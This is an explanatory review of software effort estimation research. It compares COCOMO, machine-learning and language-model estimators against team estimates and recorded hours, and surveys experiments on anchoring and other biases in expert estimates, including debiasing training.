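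Even a single project is hard to measure. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) reports that a student team built a system with 35.2 hours of human work and estimated afterwards that professionals would have needed 329 hours without AI. The researchers first calculated an advantage of 19.4 to 1, then found errors in their cost assumptions and cut it to 9.9 to 1. The 329 hours are still a guess, because nobody built the system without AI.

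## Do machine learning and language models change the result?

Machine learning and language models have not changed the result so far. Newer models can estimate directly from a task's written description, without anyone counting function points first, and some language models do this fairly well without any data from the company. But most studies score a model by how closely it matches the numbers a team assigned, which shows little about how long the work took. In a 2025 test that used recorded working time, developers' own estimates tracked it better than a language model's did.

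### COCOMO against newer methods

Researchers have proposed many estimation methods since COCOMO but have seldom checked whether the new ones are better. Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, did so on four collections of 17 to 93 projects each. They held back one project at a time and estimated it both with COCOMO II, using the constants published in 2000, and with methods that learned from the other projects in the collection.

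The table shows median errors as a percentage of the error from copying the effort of a randomly chosen past project, so 100 is no better than a random pick.

| Collection | COCOMO II | Regression tree | Most similar project | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, up to 2010 (17 projects) | 34 | 46 | 49 | 90 |
| COCOMO users, up to 2005 (93 projects) | 13 | 14 | 22 | 94 |
| NASA, up to 1993 (92 projects) | 15 | 34 | 33 | 53 |
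| Boehm's original data (63 projects) | 3 | 13 | 30 | 75 |

No newer method ranked above COCOMO II in any collection, although the regression tree trailed it by too little to count in the first two. Two analogy methods with an extra step, which discards unhelpful data before looking for similar projects, scored 87 and 100 on the first collection.

The last row is not a fair test, because Boehm built COCOMO on those projects. COCOMO II also had an advantage in the other rows, because its constants came from 161 other projects, while the other methods were fitted only to projects in the collection being tested. In the first row, that collection had 16 projects with 23 recorded facts each. The study is therefore better evidence that a good general formula helps when data are scarce than that the newer methods are poor. Its results apply only where somebody has rated every project on COCOMO's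 scales. The researchers, who included Boehm, did not compare any of the methods with human experts.

Language models can use this kind of data too, once somebody turns each project's record into a sentence. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Cost and Duration in Software Engineering Projects*, Carpenter, Wu and Eisty (2024) did this with an industry collection of 7,518 finished projects and used the sentences to fine-tune GPT-3.5, which means training the existing model further. One sentence described a client-server system in Java with a team of up to four, and the correct answer was 1,112 hours. The model's average error was 2,398 hours. Several conventional learning methods did worse, but the best had a slightly lower error of 2,311 hours. The comparison was not quite even, because the conventional methods could use only the 3,904 projects with fairly complete records.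 GPT-3.5 is also now a very old model.

### Estimating from the text of a task

Most recent research instead uses records from tracking systems such as Jira, where teams that estimate in story points usually keep their work items. Each item has a title, a description and the number of points the team gave it. A model can learn from these past items and estimate new ones.

The model first has to turn the text into numbers. The simplest way is to count words. A neural network can instead represent each text as a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The model then predicts the points from the list. If the team building the dental clinic's website once gave 5 points to "text patients the day before their appointment", a new item about reminder emails will have a similar list and probably get an estimate near 5. This is much like estimating by analogy,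 except that nobody has to choose which features to record.

Choetkiertikul, Dam and colleagues introduced the best-known model of this kind, Deep-SE, in *A deep learning model for estimating story points* (2016). They collected 23,313 items from 16 open-source projects and reported that Deep-SE consistently beat simple baselines such as giving every item the project's median number of points.

Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022), in *Agile Effort Estimation*, repeated the experiment and added 31,960 items from 26 projects. Deep-SE was significantly better than the median guess in only 8 of 42 tests. For the Usergrid project, the original study had reported an average error of 1.03 points for Deep-SE and 1.60 for the median guess. In the replication, the errors were 1.06 and 1.03, so Deep-SE performed almost exactly as reported, but the median guess was much more accurate than reported.

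A later model, GPT2SP, used the language model GPT-2, and its reported errors were 6 to 47 percent lower than Deep-SE's. Tawosi and colleagues found a bug in the code that calculated those errors. After they corrected it, GPT2SP beat both Deep-SE and the median guess in 6 of 16 projects, and its lead over the median was statistically significant in only three.

Deep-SE did beat the simple baselines, by a small margin, when Abadeer and Sabetzadeh tested it in 2021 on 4,727 items from a healthcare data company. The items' text may leave out too much. In 2018 Scott and Pfahl found that five facts about the developer, including reputation and workload, predicted story points better than the text did, and that adding the text to those facts made the predictions worse. This fits Jørgensen's view that much of what experts know about a task is missing from a model's inputs.

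### Asking a language model

Models like Deep-SE need past items from the same team, because teams use story points differently. *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* found that three such models were less accurate when trained on other projects. A new team has no past items, but it can ask a large language model for an estimate, because the model has already been trained on a large amount of text.

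In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on the 16 projects from the Deep-SE study. In the first prompt, they described the model as an expert in agile estimation, gave it one item's title and description, and asked for the story points. In a second prompt, they added five items from the same project with their points, chosen to cover the range from small to large. For comparison, they used published results for a neural network trained on 80 percent of each project's items.

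The table gives averages over the 16 projects. Rank correlation measures only whether the items come out in the right order, while ordinary correlation also depends on the spacing between them.

| Model | Rank correlation, no examples | Ordinary correlation, no examples | Ordinary correlation, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on 80% of items | 0.31 | 0.32 | n/a |
| Kimi K2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
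| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Without any examples, all four language models ranked the items better than the trained network did. Five examples helped every model, and examples that covered the whole range of point values mostly worked better than examples of the team's most common values. The trained network was still clearly better on one project, Jira Software, where its ordinary correlation was 0.53 and no language model got above 0.45 even with examples.

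These correlations are modest. The best model, at 0.45, accounts for about a fifth of the variation in story points. The test probably understates what language models can do, because Flash-Lite and Nano are small, cheap models and newer ones have overtaken all four. The researchers also limited answers to about 20 word fragments, which left the models no room to reason in writing before answering. However, prior exposure may also have inflated the results, since the items had been public for years and the models may have seen them, along with their story points, during training. The study had too few repeated runs for significance tests.

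Shetty's team reported correlations but not errors in points. Always guessing the median gives no correlation but usually a small error. The trained network's estimates in the table do correlate, but they can have larger errors. On the Mule Studio project, they were off by 5.6 points on average, whereas the median guess was off by about 3.7 in Tawosi's replication. Beating this network at ranking therefore doesn't prove that a language model would give a team usable numbers.

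Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025), in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, show how large the problem of scale can be. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, before and after fine-tuning it on each project's past items. The figures are average errors in story points:

| Project | Llama as supplied | Llama after fine-tuning | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Management | 17.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
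| Mesos | 7.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Talend Data Quality | 7.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Usergrid | 11.3 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The average Usergrid item had 3.3 points, so an error of 11.3 means that the model's estimates were on a different scale from the team's. Fine-tuning mostly corrected this. However, the last two projects had only 73 and 100 items, and the comparison did not include the median guess, which Deep-SE had mostly failed to beat.

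Bui and her colleagues built a system in which language-model agents join a game of planning poker, where they discuss estimates as well as make them. Each agent has a role, such as front-end or back-end developer. It can ask questions in a chat, give an estimate, see the other players' estimates, defend its own by pointing to similar past items, and estimate again in the next round.

Twelve people tried the system on an invented online shop, in sessions that each had three developers, two agents and one of the researchers as product owner. Two-thirds agreed that the agents helped the group reach consensus efficiently, and all thought AI could benefit teams in this work. Only a third thought an agent could replace an expert. The participants, whom the researchers had recruited through their own networks, gave these opinions after a session of about half an hour. The accuracy test used a single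 agent without discussion, so there is no evidence yet that talking to the agents improves estimates.

### Judging two tasks at a time

Another way to reduce the work is to ask people an easier question. In *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning*, Khan and colleagues proposed showing developers two items and asking only which one needs more effort. A neural network then gives each item a score. If people judged item A to be larger, the penalty during training is:

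penalty = max(0, 1 − (score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2.5 and B scores 2.1, the order is right but the gap is only 0.4, so the penalty is 0.6. The penalty falls to zero once A's score is at least 1 higher than B's. After many such pairs, the scores put all the items in order.

On the same 16 projects, a network trained this way had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with the team's story points, compared with 0.31 for the same kind of network trained on the points themselves and 0.23 for GPT2SP. The researchers derived each comparison from the recorded points instead of asking developers to compare the items, and real comparisons might contain more mistakes, or different ones.

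In a separate test with people, five professionals gave story points to ten items and then picked the larger item in each of ten pairs. They took an average of 38 seconds per item and 31 per pair, even though a pair has twice as much text. They were also slightly more confident about the pairs (3.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for single items). But two of the five were slower with pairs, and the researchers had deliberately chosen short, clearly worded items. Six student teams, working on items from their own course projects, also saved time with pairs, but less than the professionals did.

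The professionals' choices agreed with the recorded points in 38 of 50 cases. Such comparisons only rank the items, so a team that wants to know how much work fits into the next two weeks still has to assign numbers to them.

Comparing two items does not seem to be easier for language models than estimating each one separately. When Shetty and colleagues asked DeepSeek which of two items had more points, it was right 63 percent of the time. When they compared its separate estimates for the two items, the item with the larger estimate had more points 74 percent of the time. The other three models showed the same pattern.

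### When the target is itself an estimate

All these story-point studies treat the number that people assigned to each item as the correct answer. Their data can therefore show that a model matches those people, but not that it is better than them, however much the models improve.

Suppose a team's estimates are always 40 percent too low. Model A has learned to copy the team's estimates perfectly. Model B's estimates are close to the actual hours.

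| | Actual hours | Team | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an appointment | 10 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Reminder emails | 20 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Calendar page | 50 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Link to patient records | 100 | 60 | 60 | 105 |
| Average error against the team's estimates | | | 0% | 65% |
| Average error against the actual hours | | 40% | 40% | 9% |

A study that had only the team's estimates would give Model A a perfect score and Model B a much worse one. Using correlation instead would still rank the worse model first, because Model A's correlation with the team's estimates would be exactly 1 and Model B's would be slightly lower.

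For story points, a constant bias like this one does little harm. A team that usually completes 30 points in two weeks will plan for 30 points, and it makes no difference if every item should have had more points. An uneven bias is more serious. If the team underestimates the work of linking to outside systems but gets everything else right, two weeks full of that work will overrun. A model trained on the team's past points will make the same mistake.

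It is also unclear how high a good model should score. The five professionals in Khan's experiment were not on the team that assigned the points, and the rank correlation between their estimates and the recorded ones averaged about 0.37. With only ten items the figure is rough, but it is close to what the language models achieved. A model may fall short of perfect agreement because it misses something in the text, or because the team's points depend on things that nobody outside the team could know.

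The Deep-SE researchers tried to make the story points more accurate by adjusting them with information recorded after each item was finished. Tawosi's team could not repeat this step because the necessary data were missing.

A model that reproduces a team's estimates can still be useful, because it could save some of the time spent on planning poker. But finding out whether models estimate better than people requires records of the time the work actually took.

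### Scores against the time actually spent

A few studies have compared the accuracy of models and people, rather than testing how well models predict people's estimates. Tawosi reports that Abrahamsson and colleagues did this in 2011 with a model that used each item's length, its priority and whether it contained any of 15 common keywords. In one of their two industrial projects the developers did better than the model, and in the other the model's accuracy was within the range of the developers'. Alhamed and Storer's study, in which experts did slightly better, also used recorded time.

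Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports a more recent test. Anthropic wanted to use its language model Claude to estimate how long people's tasks would take without AI, so it first checked the accuracy of such estimates on 1,000 tasks from open-source projects. For each task, developers had recorded both an estimate and the time they spent.

| Estimates from | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on a logarithmic scale |
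|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic calls the model's estimates "only slightly worse" than the developers' own. That is fair for how well the estimates rank the tasks by actual time, but the gap in the table's last column is much larger. On a logarithmic scale, the developers' estimates account for about 45 percent of the variation in actual time, compared with 21 to 23 percent for the model's.

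Claude's estimates were also too close together. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and overall it tended to estimate too high more than the developers did. Some of this is unavoidable, because an estimator who can't tell which tasks will be long does best by staying near the middle. The pattern is therefore mostly another sign that the model had less information.

The model had much less information than the developers, who knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took. Its prompt contained only the title and description, and it had to answer with a number and no explanation. A current model with access to the code and the team's past tickets might do considerably better. The developers' estimates may also have been self-fulfilling, which would have given them an advantage. Correlations also don't show whether either side's estimates were consistently too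 high or too low.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on benchmark tasks in *BRIDGE*. They gave each model the task description and some reference tasks, and asked how many minutes an expert would need. For a set of security puzzles from hacking competitions, both models got the order of the tasks broadly right but consistently overestimated the time. However, the recorded times came from the first competitor to solve each puzzle, who is likely to be much faster than an ordinary expert.

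The models did worse on a set of 500 real programming problems, where their estimates were again too close together and poorly separated the longer tasks from the shorter ones. But the target is again a problem, because the times for these tasks are themselves estimates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, explains that contractors estimated how long an engineer would need, using four broad categories. METR had people do two of the tasks in the one-to-four-hour category, and both took between two and three hours. This is reassuring, but two tasks are too few to validate the estimates for the other 498.

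Liu's team had more success with a method that does not use the task description. They recorded which AI models succeeded at each task, calculated a difficulty score from the pattern, and converted the score into human working time using tasks for which METR had human times. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. For the security puzzles, 92 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded time, though the researchers had left out every puzzle that no model could solve. The method is of little use for planning because many models have to attempt the work before it can be estimated.

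Timing matters in the same way for the highest figure any of these sources reports, a correlation of 0.74 on a logarithmic scale. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) gives this figure for a specially tuned model. Cognition sells Devin, an AI coding agent, and uses the model to estimate how many hours of engineering work each Devin session is worth. The model makes this estimate after the session, when the results can be inspected, whereas a company preparing a bid has only the client's request.

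## How do anchors and other biases affect expert estimates?

Experts' estimates compare well with those of formulas and language models, but things unrelated to the work can change what experts estimate. The best-studied influence is an anchor, a number that someone sees before estimating. In short experiments, anchors have cut estimates by more than three quarters or quadrupled them. When companies estimated much as they normally would, a similar anchor lowered the typical estimate by about a quarter. Training may reduce the effect, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

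### How experts reach a number

Developers usually split the work into parts or recall something similar, and then settle on a number of hours. Jørgensen studied that last step in *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*. He recorded seven teams at a large consultancy in Norway, each with a project manager and one or two developers, while they spent four hours estimating two projects. The teams made more than 500 estimates. In about 80 percent of the exchanges that led to a number, nobody described how they had arrived at it.

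Half of those exchanges involved haggling. For example, one developer felt that 180 hours of programming was very low, the project leader suggested adding 40 hours of analysis, and the figures rose until the developer was comfortable. About 5 percent of the exchanges used a rule of thumb, such as 6 hours for a simple screen, 15 for a medium one and 60 for a difficult one. Another 5 percent compared the task with earlier work. Nobody explained what made a screen "medium" or an earlier project similar.

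Asking people to write down their reasoning did not help much. About 60 percent of the descriptions of how estimators had worked on 52 projects did not explain the last step. Jørgensen thinks people are unable, rather than unwilling, to explain it.

Estimating a project part by part may also lead teams to draw less on past projects. The teams spent 19 percent of their discussion searching for similar projects when they estimated a project as a whole, and none when they estimated it part by part. Their instructions partly explain this, since they suggested comparisons only for the first method. Making fewer comparisons could lead to more optimistic estimates. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, cite psychological research in which people were more optimistic when they thought through the steps ahead than when they considered how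 long similar work had taken.

An expert's estimates of the same task can also vary from day to day. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *A Preliminary Study of Sequence Effects in Judgment-based Software Development Work-Effort Estimation*, list this among the known weaknesses of expert estimates, citing their experiment in which seven experienced professionals estimated 60 tasks over three monthly sessions. Estimates can also differ widely between estimators. When 35 companies bid for the same project, the highest bid was almost 30 times the lowest, and the companies with the least relevant experience typically bid lowest.

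People seem to underestimate how uncertain their estimates are. A developer might estimate 140 hours for the dental clinic's website and be 90 percent sure that it will take between 110 and 190. If she judges her uncertainty correctly, nine out of ten such ranges will contain the actual effort. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik report that in software projects only 60 to 70 percent do. The actual effort therefore falls outside the range three or four times as often as estimators expect.

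### Numbers from customers and colleagues

In the best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants spun it, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen report in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* that the median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65, although the participants believed the number was random.

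In software estimation, the anchor often comes from a customer. Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2004) found that a customer's expectation strongly affected professionals' estimates even when the professionals knew that the customer could not judge the work. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) reports results from an experiment with this design. Software professionals at a seminar estimated the effort for the same system. One group read that the customer thought 1,000 hours reasonable, another read the same statement with 50 hours, and a third read nothing about the customer's view. The first two groups also read that the customer knew very little about the effort involved and that they should not let the figure affect them.

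The average estimate was 555 hours in the group that saw a figure of 1,000, 456 in the group that saw no figure and 99 in the group that saw 50. Most participants said that the figure had not affected them at all. The low figure moved the average by 357 hours and the high one by only 99. This is a problem for projects that already tend to overrun, because a customer with a small budget is likely to name a low figure.

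The psychologist Erik Løhre ran similar experiments with 381 professional developers for a doctorate. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes two of them. In the first, developers estimated how long a searchable library system would take. Løhre first asked some of them whether it would take less than ten hours. That group estimated 30 hours, compared with about 60 for the others.

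In the second, he asked whether a web application that shows information on maps would take less than 1,000 hours, which is about six months' work. Nearly everyone agreed that it would, but they then estimated 160 hours on average, while developers who had not heard the question estimated 40. An anchor can therefore affect people even after they recognise that it is far too high.

Experience seems to help somewhat. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, cite a finding from *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates* (Løhre and Jørgensen, 2016) that people with more years in the profession were less influenced by anchors and more accurate, though still biased. They caution that this was an incidental result, not a controlled test of experience.

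### Why anchors work

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for anchoring. The oldest is that people start from the anchor and adjust it until the answer seems acceptable, but stop too soon. Someone who starts at 1,000 hours may stop at 160, because 160 no longer seems too high, while someone who starts at ten may stop at 30.

Another explanation is selective recall. A developer who considers whether a job could take less than ten hours may think of small jobs that went smoothly. When she then makes her own estimate, she remembers those jobs more easily than the ones that went badly.

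The third explanation is social. People give weight to what others tell them, and a developer may suspect that the customer knows something or may want to give an answer the customer will like. Shepperd and his co-authors see evidence for all three explanations and think each may contribute.

The social explanation can't cover every case, because random numbers from a wheel of fortune also anchor people's estimates. Lorko and colleagues also found strong anchoring when people had a financial reason to ignore the anchor. They asked 93 people to estimate how long they would need to judge 400 simple comparisons, such as whether one two-digit number was larger than another. An exact estimate earned 4.50 Australian dollars, and each second of error reduced this by five cents, down to zero. Before the first estimate, some participants had to say whether they would need more or less than 3 minutes,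 and others more or less than 20.

| | Asked about 3 minutes | No anchor | Asked about 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate, first round | 330 seconds | 480 seconds | 890 seconds |
| Median actual time, first round | 683 seconds | 705 seconds | 728 seconds |
| Median estimate, third round | 420 seconds | 550 seconds | 780 seconds |
| Median actual time, third round | 571 seconds | 571 seconds | 617 seconds |

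The anchors changed people's estimates but not how fast they worked. The anchors still had some effect in the third round, after people had done the task twice, although nobody had told them how long they had taken. The experiment used students and a dull laboratory task, but it shows that anchoring doesn't depend on a customer or on careless answers.

A study of 374 developers suggests that social factors also matter. Jørgensen and Grimstad hired the developers from outsourcing companies in several countries and gave them estimation tasks with irrelevant or misleading information. According to the summary in *Software development estimation biases* (Aranda, 2012), this information biased estimates in every country, with no strong and systematic differences between countries. The bias was larger among developers who saw themselves as more "interdependent", meaning that they put more emphasis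 on relationships and social context. These developers also gave lower estimates.

Jørgensen and Grimstad suggest that such people search harder for indirect messages, have more trouble ignoring irrelevant context and care more about giving a socially desirable answer. Only the last is clearly a wish to please. Researchers also can't assign people a view of themselves, so the result is a correlation, and something else about these developers could explain it.

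Anchoring is probably a partly cognitive effect that social pressure can add to. Assuring developers that nobody will mind a high estimate might therefore reduce the social pressure but would not remove the cognitive effect. Keeping the anchor from them would address both.

### Asking how much fits into a week

The way someone asks for an estimate can also introduce an anchor. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik gave 54 employees of a web company the same system description, divided into small requirements. One group estimated the hours for the whole system. The other group first estimated how many requirements the company could finish in the first week, with about 30 hours of work, and then how many hours the rest would take.

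The median total was 220 hours for the first group and 85 for the second, after adding 30 hours to the second group's estimate for the rest. The two totals should have been roughly equal. The second group's median was about 10 hours per requirement in the first week and 13 after that, compared with about 28 for the first group.

With other professionals and slightly different instructions, the medians were 200 and 120 hours. That difference was not statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The lower estimates were probably too optimistic, but nobody built the system, so the actual effort is unknown. When 46 companies estimated almost the same system under more normal conditions, their median was 190 hours.

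Two experiments with students indicate that the length of the period people first consider acts as an anchor for their time estimates. In one, students estimated how long a friend would need to copy 24 pages by hand. Those who first considered how many pages she could copy in half an hour estimated 270 minutes, and those who first considered how many she could copy in two hours estimated 420 minutes.

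The students typically expected four pages in half an hour but only eight in two hours. At the first rate, 24 pages would take three hours, and at the second, six. People may overestimate how much fits into a short period and then use that speed to estimate the rest of the work.

Many software teams plan a week or two at a time, so they regularly face questions like "How much can you complete this week?" Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik advise against asking this. A manager could instead ask how much effort similar tasks took, or compare the size of the new work with what the team normally finishes in a week.

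### From the laboratory to 46 companies

Most of these experiments gave people a few minutes to estimate work they would never do. Jørgensen and Grimstad therefore paid 46 companies in 12 countries an average of about $1,500 each to estimate the same five projects. The companies knew they would not get the development work, but they didn't know they were in an experiment. They planned to spend between 40 and 200 hours on the estimates and assigned people who had experience with similar projects.

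Each company received, at random, either the original description of a project or an altered one. One alteration shortened the document from 12 pages to 3 without changing a word. Another added a preliminary budget of 10,000 dollars, or about 100 hours of work, with a note that it was not based on any knowledge of the real cost. A third added that the client expected the system within three weeks.

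The table compares Jørgensen's early figures from this experiment with his figures for similar laboratory experiments. The field figures are medians and the laboratory ones are averages.

| Change to the description | Laboratory estimates | Field estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Same text on fewer pages | 117 instead of 173 hours (32% lower) | 295 instead of 330 hours (11% lower) |
| Client's unrealistically low figure | 99 instead of 456 hours (78% lower) | 724 instead of 956 hours (24% lower) |
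| Very short development period | n/a | 142 instead of 214 hours (34% lower) |

In both settings, the client's figure was roughly a tenth of the estimate people gave without it, but it influenced estimates much less in the field. More time, more relevant experience and teamwork may all have reduced its influence, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

In 2008 Jørgensen called the field effects of the low budget and the short deadline large and statistically significant. The article published in 2011 was more cautious and concluded that the effects were much smaller than in the laboratory. According to Aranda (2011), most effects in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* seemed to be present but were often too weak to reach statistical significance.

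An effect of this size could still matter. If the 956-hour project really took that long, a company that had estimated 724 hours would overrun by 32 percent. According to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of research in the field, managers who anchor on a low estimate can overestimate how productive their developers are, and the developers then feel pressure to work harder to get back on schedule.

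The effect of the short deadline is especially hard to justify. A deadline limits the number of weeks but not the number of hours, and Jørgensen points out that squeezing the work into less time should, if anything, increase the effort.

For a client choosing a supplier, the differences between companies are a bigger problem than the anchor. Estimates for the project with the low budget ranged from 240 to 3,371 hours. A client can reduce this problem by taking the median of several companies' estimates, but that would not remove the effect of an anchor that every company had seen.

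### Irrelevant details and misleading comparisons

Information without any numbers can also change an estimate. In another of Jørgensen's experiments, professionals estimated a programming task at 20 hours on average from the original description and 39 hours from a version with added irrelevant details, such as which programs the users had on their computers. Developers also give lower estimates when a client calls a change a "minor extension" than when the client calls it "new functionality".

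Comparisons with other tasks can also mislead experts, although recalling similar work is one of the main ways they estimate. In *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen gave 69 developers descriptions of a large and a small system. The large one, a database of scientific studies, had taken more than 200 hours, and the small one, a registration page for a summer party, had taken less than 20. Half the developers estimated how many more hours the large system would take, and the other half estimated how many fewer hours the small one would take.

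| Question | Estimated difference | Estimate for the large system |
|---|---|---|
| How many more hours for the large system? | 80 hours | 150 hours |
| How many fewer hours for the small system? | 40 hours | 64 hours |
| Actual effort | at least 180 hours | more than 200 hours |

Both groups thought the systems were far more alike than they were, and the second group was much further off. Jørgensen explains this with Tversky's theory that people check whether the reference shares the features of the thing they are judging, and neglect features that only the reference has. When the large system is the reference, developers neglect much of what makes it large. When Jørgensen repeated the experiment with 45 students and offered prizes for accuracy, the results were very similar.

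Story points depend on comparisons with a reference item. Jørgensen trained 62 developers to use them and set the reference item at 10 points. Developers whose reference was the smaller of two items gave the larger one 23 points, or 2.3 times the size. Those whose reference was the larger item gave the smaller one 3 points, which makes the larger one 3.3 times as big. The larger item had actually taken at least three times the effort. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant, but a test with 21 professionals in Poland had a similar result and suggested that a medium-sized reference works best.

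Developers may compare tasks even when nobody asks them to. Grimstad and Jørgensen asked 56 professionals at one company to estimate a medium-sized task after either a small or a large one. The median estimate was 95 hours after the small task and 195 after the large one. The gap also appeared among those who considered themselves competent to estimate the work, with medians of 60 and 125 hours. In a second company, with only 17 participants, the medians were 72 and 90 hours, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

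A team that works through a list of tasks could reduce this problem by starting with a medium-sized one and avoiding big jumps in size. Jørgensen expects comparison biases to be weak or absent when estimators know both tasks very well. He found none when he asked Ukrainian developers to compare the populations of Ukraine and Russia.

### Whether training helps

Shepperd and colleagues tested whether developers who learn about biases are less affected by anchors. Their study covered 410 professional developers from 15 companies in seven countries. Some attended a workshop of two to three hours on anchoring, over-optimism and other biases. Immediately afterwards, they answered a question about how many lines of code they had written per hour on their last project. The comparison group was 292 developers who had answered the same question in earlier experiments without a workshop.

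Before estimating how many lines they had written per hour, each developer was asked at random either whether the figure was more than 1 (the low anchor) or whether it was fewer than 200 (the high anchor). Across all 410 developers, the high-anchor group's average estimate was about 60 lines per hour above the low-anchor group's.

The researchers express this as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. To limit the influence of extreme answers, they left out the highest and lowest 20 percent when calculating averages. The standard deviation was about 51 lines, so d was 1.19. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. If the answers followed a bell curve, a d of 1.19 would mean that about 88 percent of the high-anchor group gave answers above the low-anchor group's average.

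The paper's abstract gives the impression that the workshop reduced this effect from 1.19 to 0.72. But the 0.72 is the difference between people who attended and people who didn't, regardless of which anchor they saw. The average answers, in lines per hour, show how much anchoring remained:

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| High anchor | 93 | 38 |
| Low anchor | 19 | 13 |
| Difference | 74 | 25 |

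The difference in answers between the anchor groups was two-thirds smaller among those who had attended the workshop. Dividing each difference by the within-group standard deviation gives a d of about 1.7 without the workshop and 1.2 with it. The reduction is smaller on this scale because attendees' answers also varied less. A large anchoring effect remained by either measure.

The workshop may not have caused the whole reduction, because the researchers did not assign attendance at random. Everyone sampled in New Zealand and Britain attended, while nobody sampled in Romania, Nepal or Vietnam did. Average answers ranged from 15 lines per hour in Britain to 75 in Nepal and Vietnam, so the researchers left those three countries out of the comparison, which reduced it to 272 developers. The two groups may still have differed in other ways, such as how much code they really wrote.

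The pattern of the answers is some evidence that the workshop helped. If attendees had simply been less productive, their answers should have been lower by a similar proportion after both anchors. After the high anchor, the median was 30 for attendees and 100 for non-attendees, but after the low anchor it was 10 for both groups.

The training may still not improve real estimates. The developers had just heard about anchoring, so some may have recognised the question as a test. Nobody knew their true productivity, so it's unclear whether their answers became more accurate. The workshop also did little to reduce the effect of low anchors, which make estimates in hours too optimistic. The researchers note that the benefit may not last.

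Earlier research on such training in other fields had mixed results. Shepperd and his co-authors cite one study in which it modestly reduced several biases, including anchoring. In another they cite, on oil and gas professionals, it reduced overconfidence but not anchoring.

Jørgensen argued in 2008 that the only really effective method was to remove misleading information before anyone estimates. He proposed that one person prepare a package with the requirements and other relevant facts, leaving out information such as the client's budget. Other people would then use the package to estimate the most likely effort, and anyone who knew what answer the client hoped for would not take part in estimating. The estimators could read the less important material afterwards, but would need a very good argument to change their estimate. If the estimate was too high for the client's budget, the team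 would remove or simplify features rather than lower the estimate for the original work.

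## Do statistical methods reduce anchoring and related biases?

Statistical methods should reduce anchoring, because a number that isn't one of a formula's inputs can't change the result. But people supply most of the inputs, and an anchor can influence the values they choose. The most direct experiment included only seven people who used models, too few to show whether the models helped. Field data suggest that models may prevent some of the largest overruns, but this evidence is also weak. Language models offer less protection than a formula, because any figure the client mentions becomes part of the text the model processes.

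### How an anchor gets into a formula

Suppose the dental clinic says that its booking website should take about 50 hours. The developer who estimates by intuition may then settle on much less than 140 hours. Her colleague multiplies 30 function points by 4 hours per point and gets 120 hours. If he settled on the 30 and the 4 before he heard the clinic's figure, it can't have influenced his estimate.

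Often, though, the estimator hears the figure first. A low figure may make the system sound small, so he underestimates its size. COCOMO's formula for organic projects carries this error into the effort estimate almost unchanged. With its exponent of 1.05, a size that is 30 percent too low gives an effort estimate that is 31 percent too low, because 0.7^1.05 is 0.69. For a system that will have 32,000 lines of code, this error lowers Intermediate COCOMO's estimate from 122 person-months to 84.

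The same optimism can affect the ratings. If four ratings are slightly too favourable and each lowers the estimate by 10 percent, together they lower it by 34 percent, because 0.9^4 is about 0.66, yet none of them would look suspicious. Combined with the size error, they reduce the estimate from 122 person-months to 55.

Function points leave less room for this. In the clinic's count of 30, only the booking function and the reminder emails are rated average, and everything else is already rated low. Rating those two low would remove one point each and reduce the estimate from 120 to 112 hours. To go much lower, the colleague would have to leave whole functions off the list, which a reviewer could spot fairly easily, at least once the requirements are complete.

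A figure in hours may also have less influence on a size count than on an estimate in hours. Aranda (2005), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, cites psychological research showing that anchors have more influence when their meaning is related to the question. "About 50 hours" is a possible answer to "How long will it take?" but not to "How many screens does it need?" However, in a survey that Aranda also cites, professionals were better at estimating effort than size. People who are unsure of an answer have more reason to rely on a number they have heard.

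An anchor can also influence the choice of formula, which, as Jørgensen points out, is usually a matter of judgement too. Using the company's five past projects, different formulas gave estimates for the clinic's website ranging from 112 hours, with a tree, to 153, with three equally weighted neighbours. Someone who knows that the client hopes for about 110 hours could pick the tree and defend the choice on technical grounds, or simply run any formula and then change the result.

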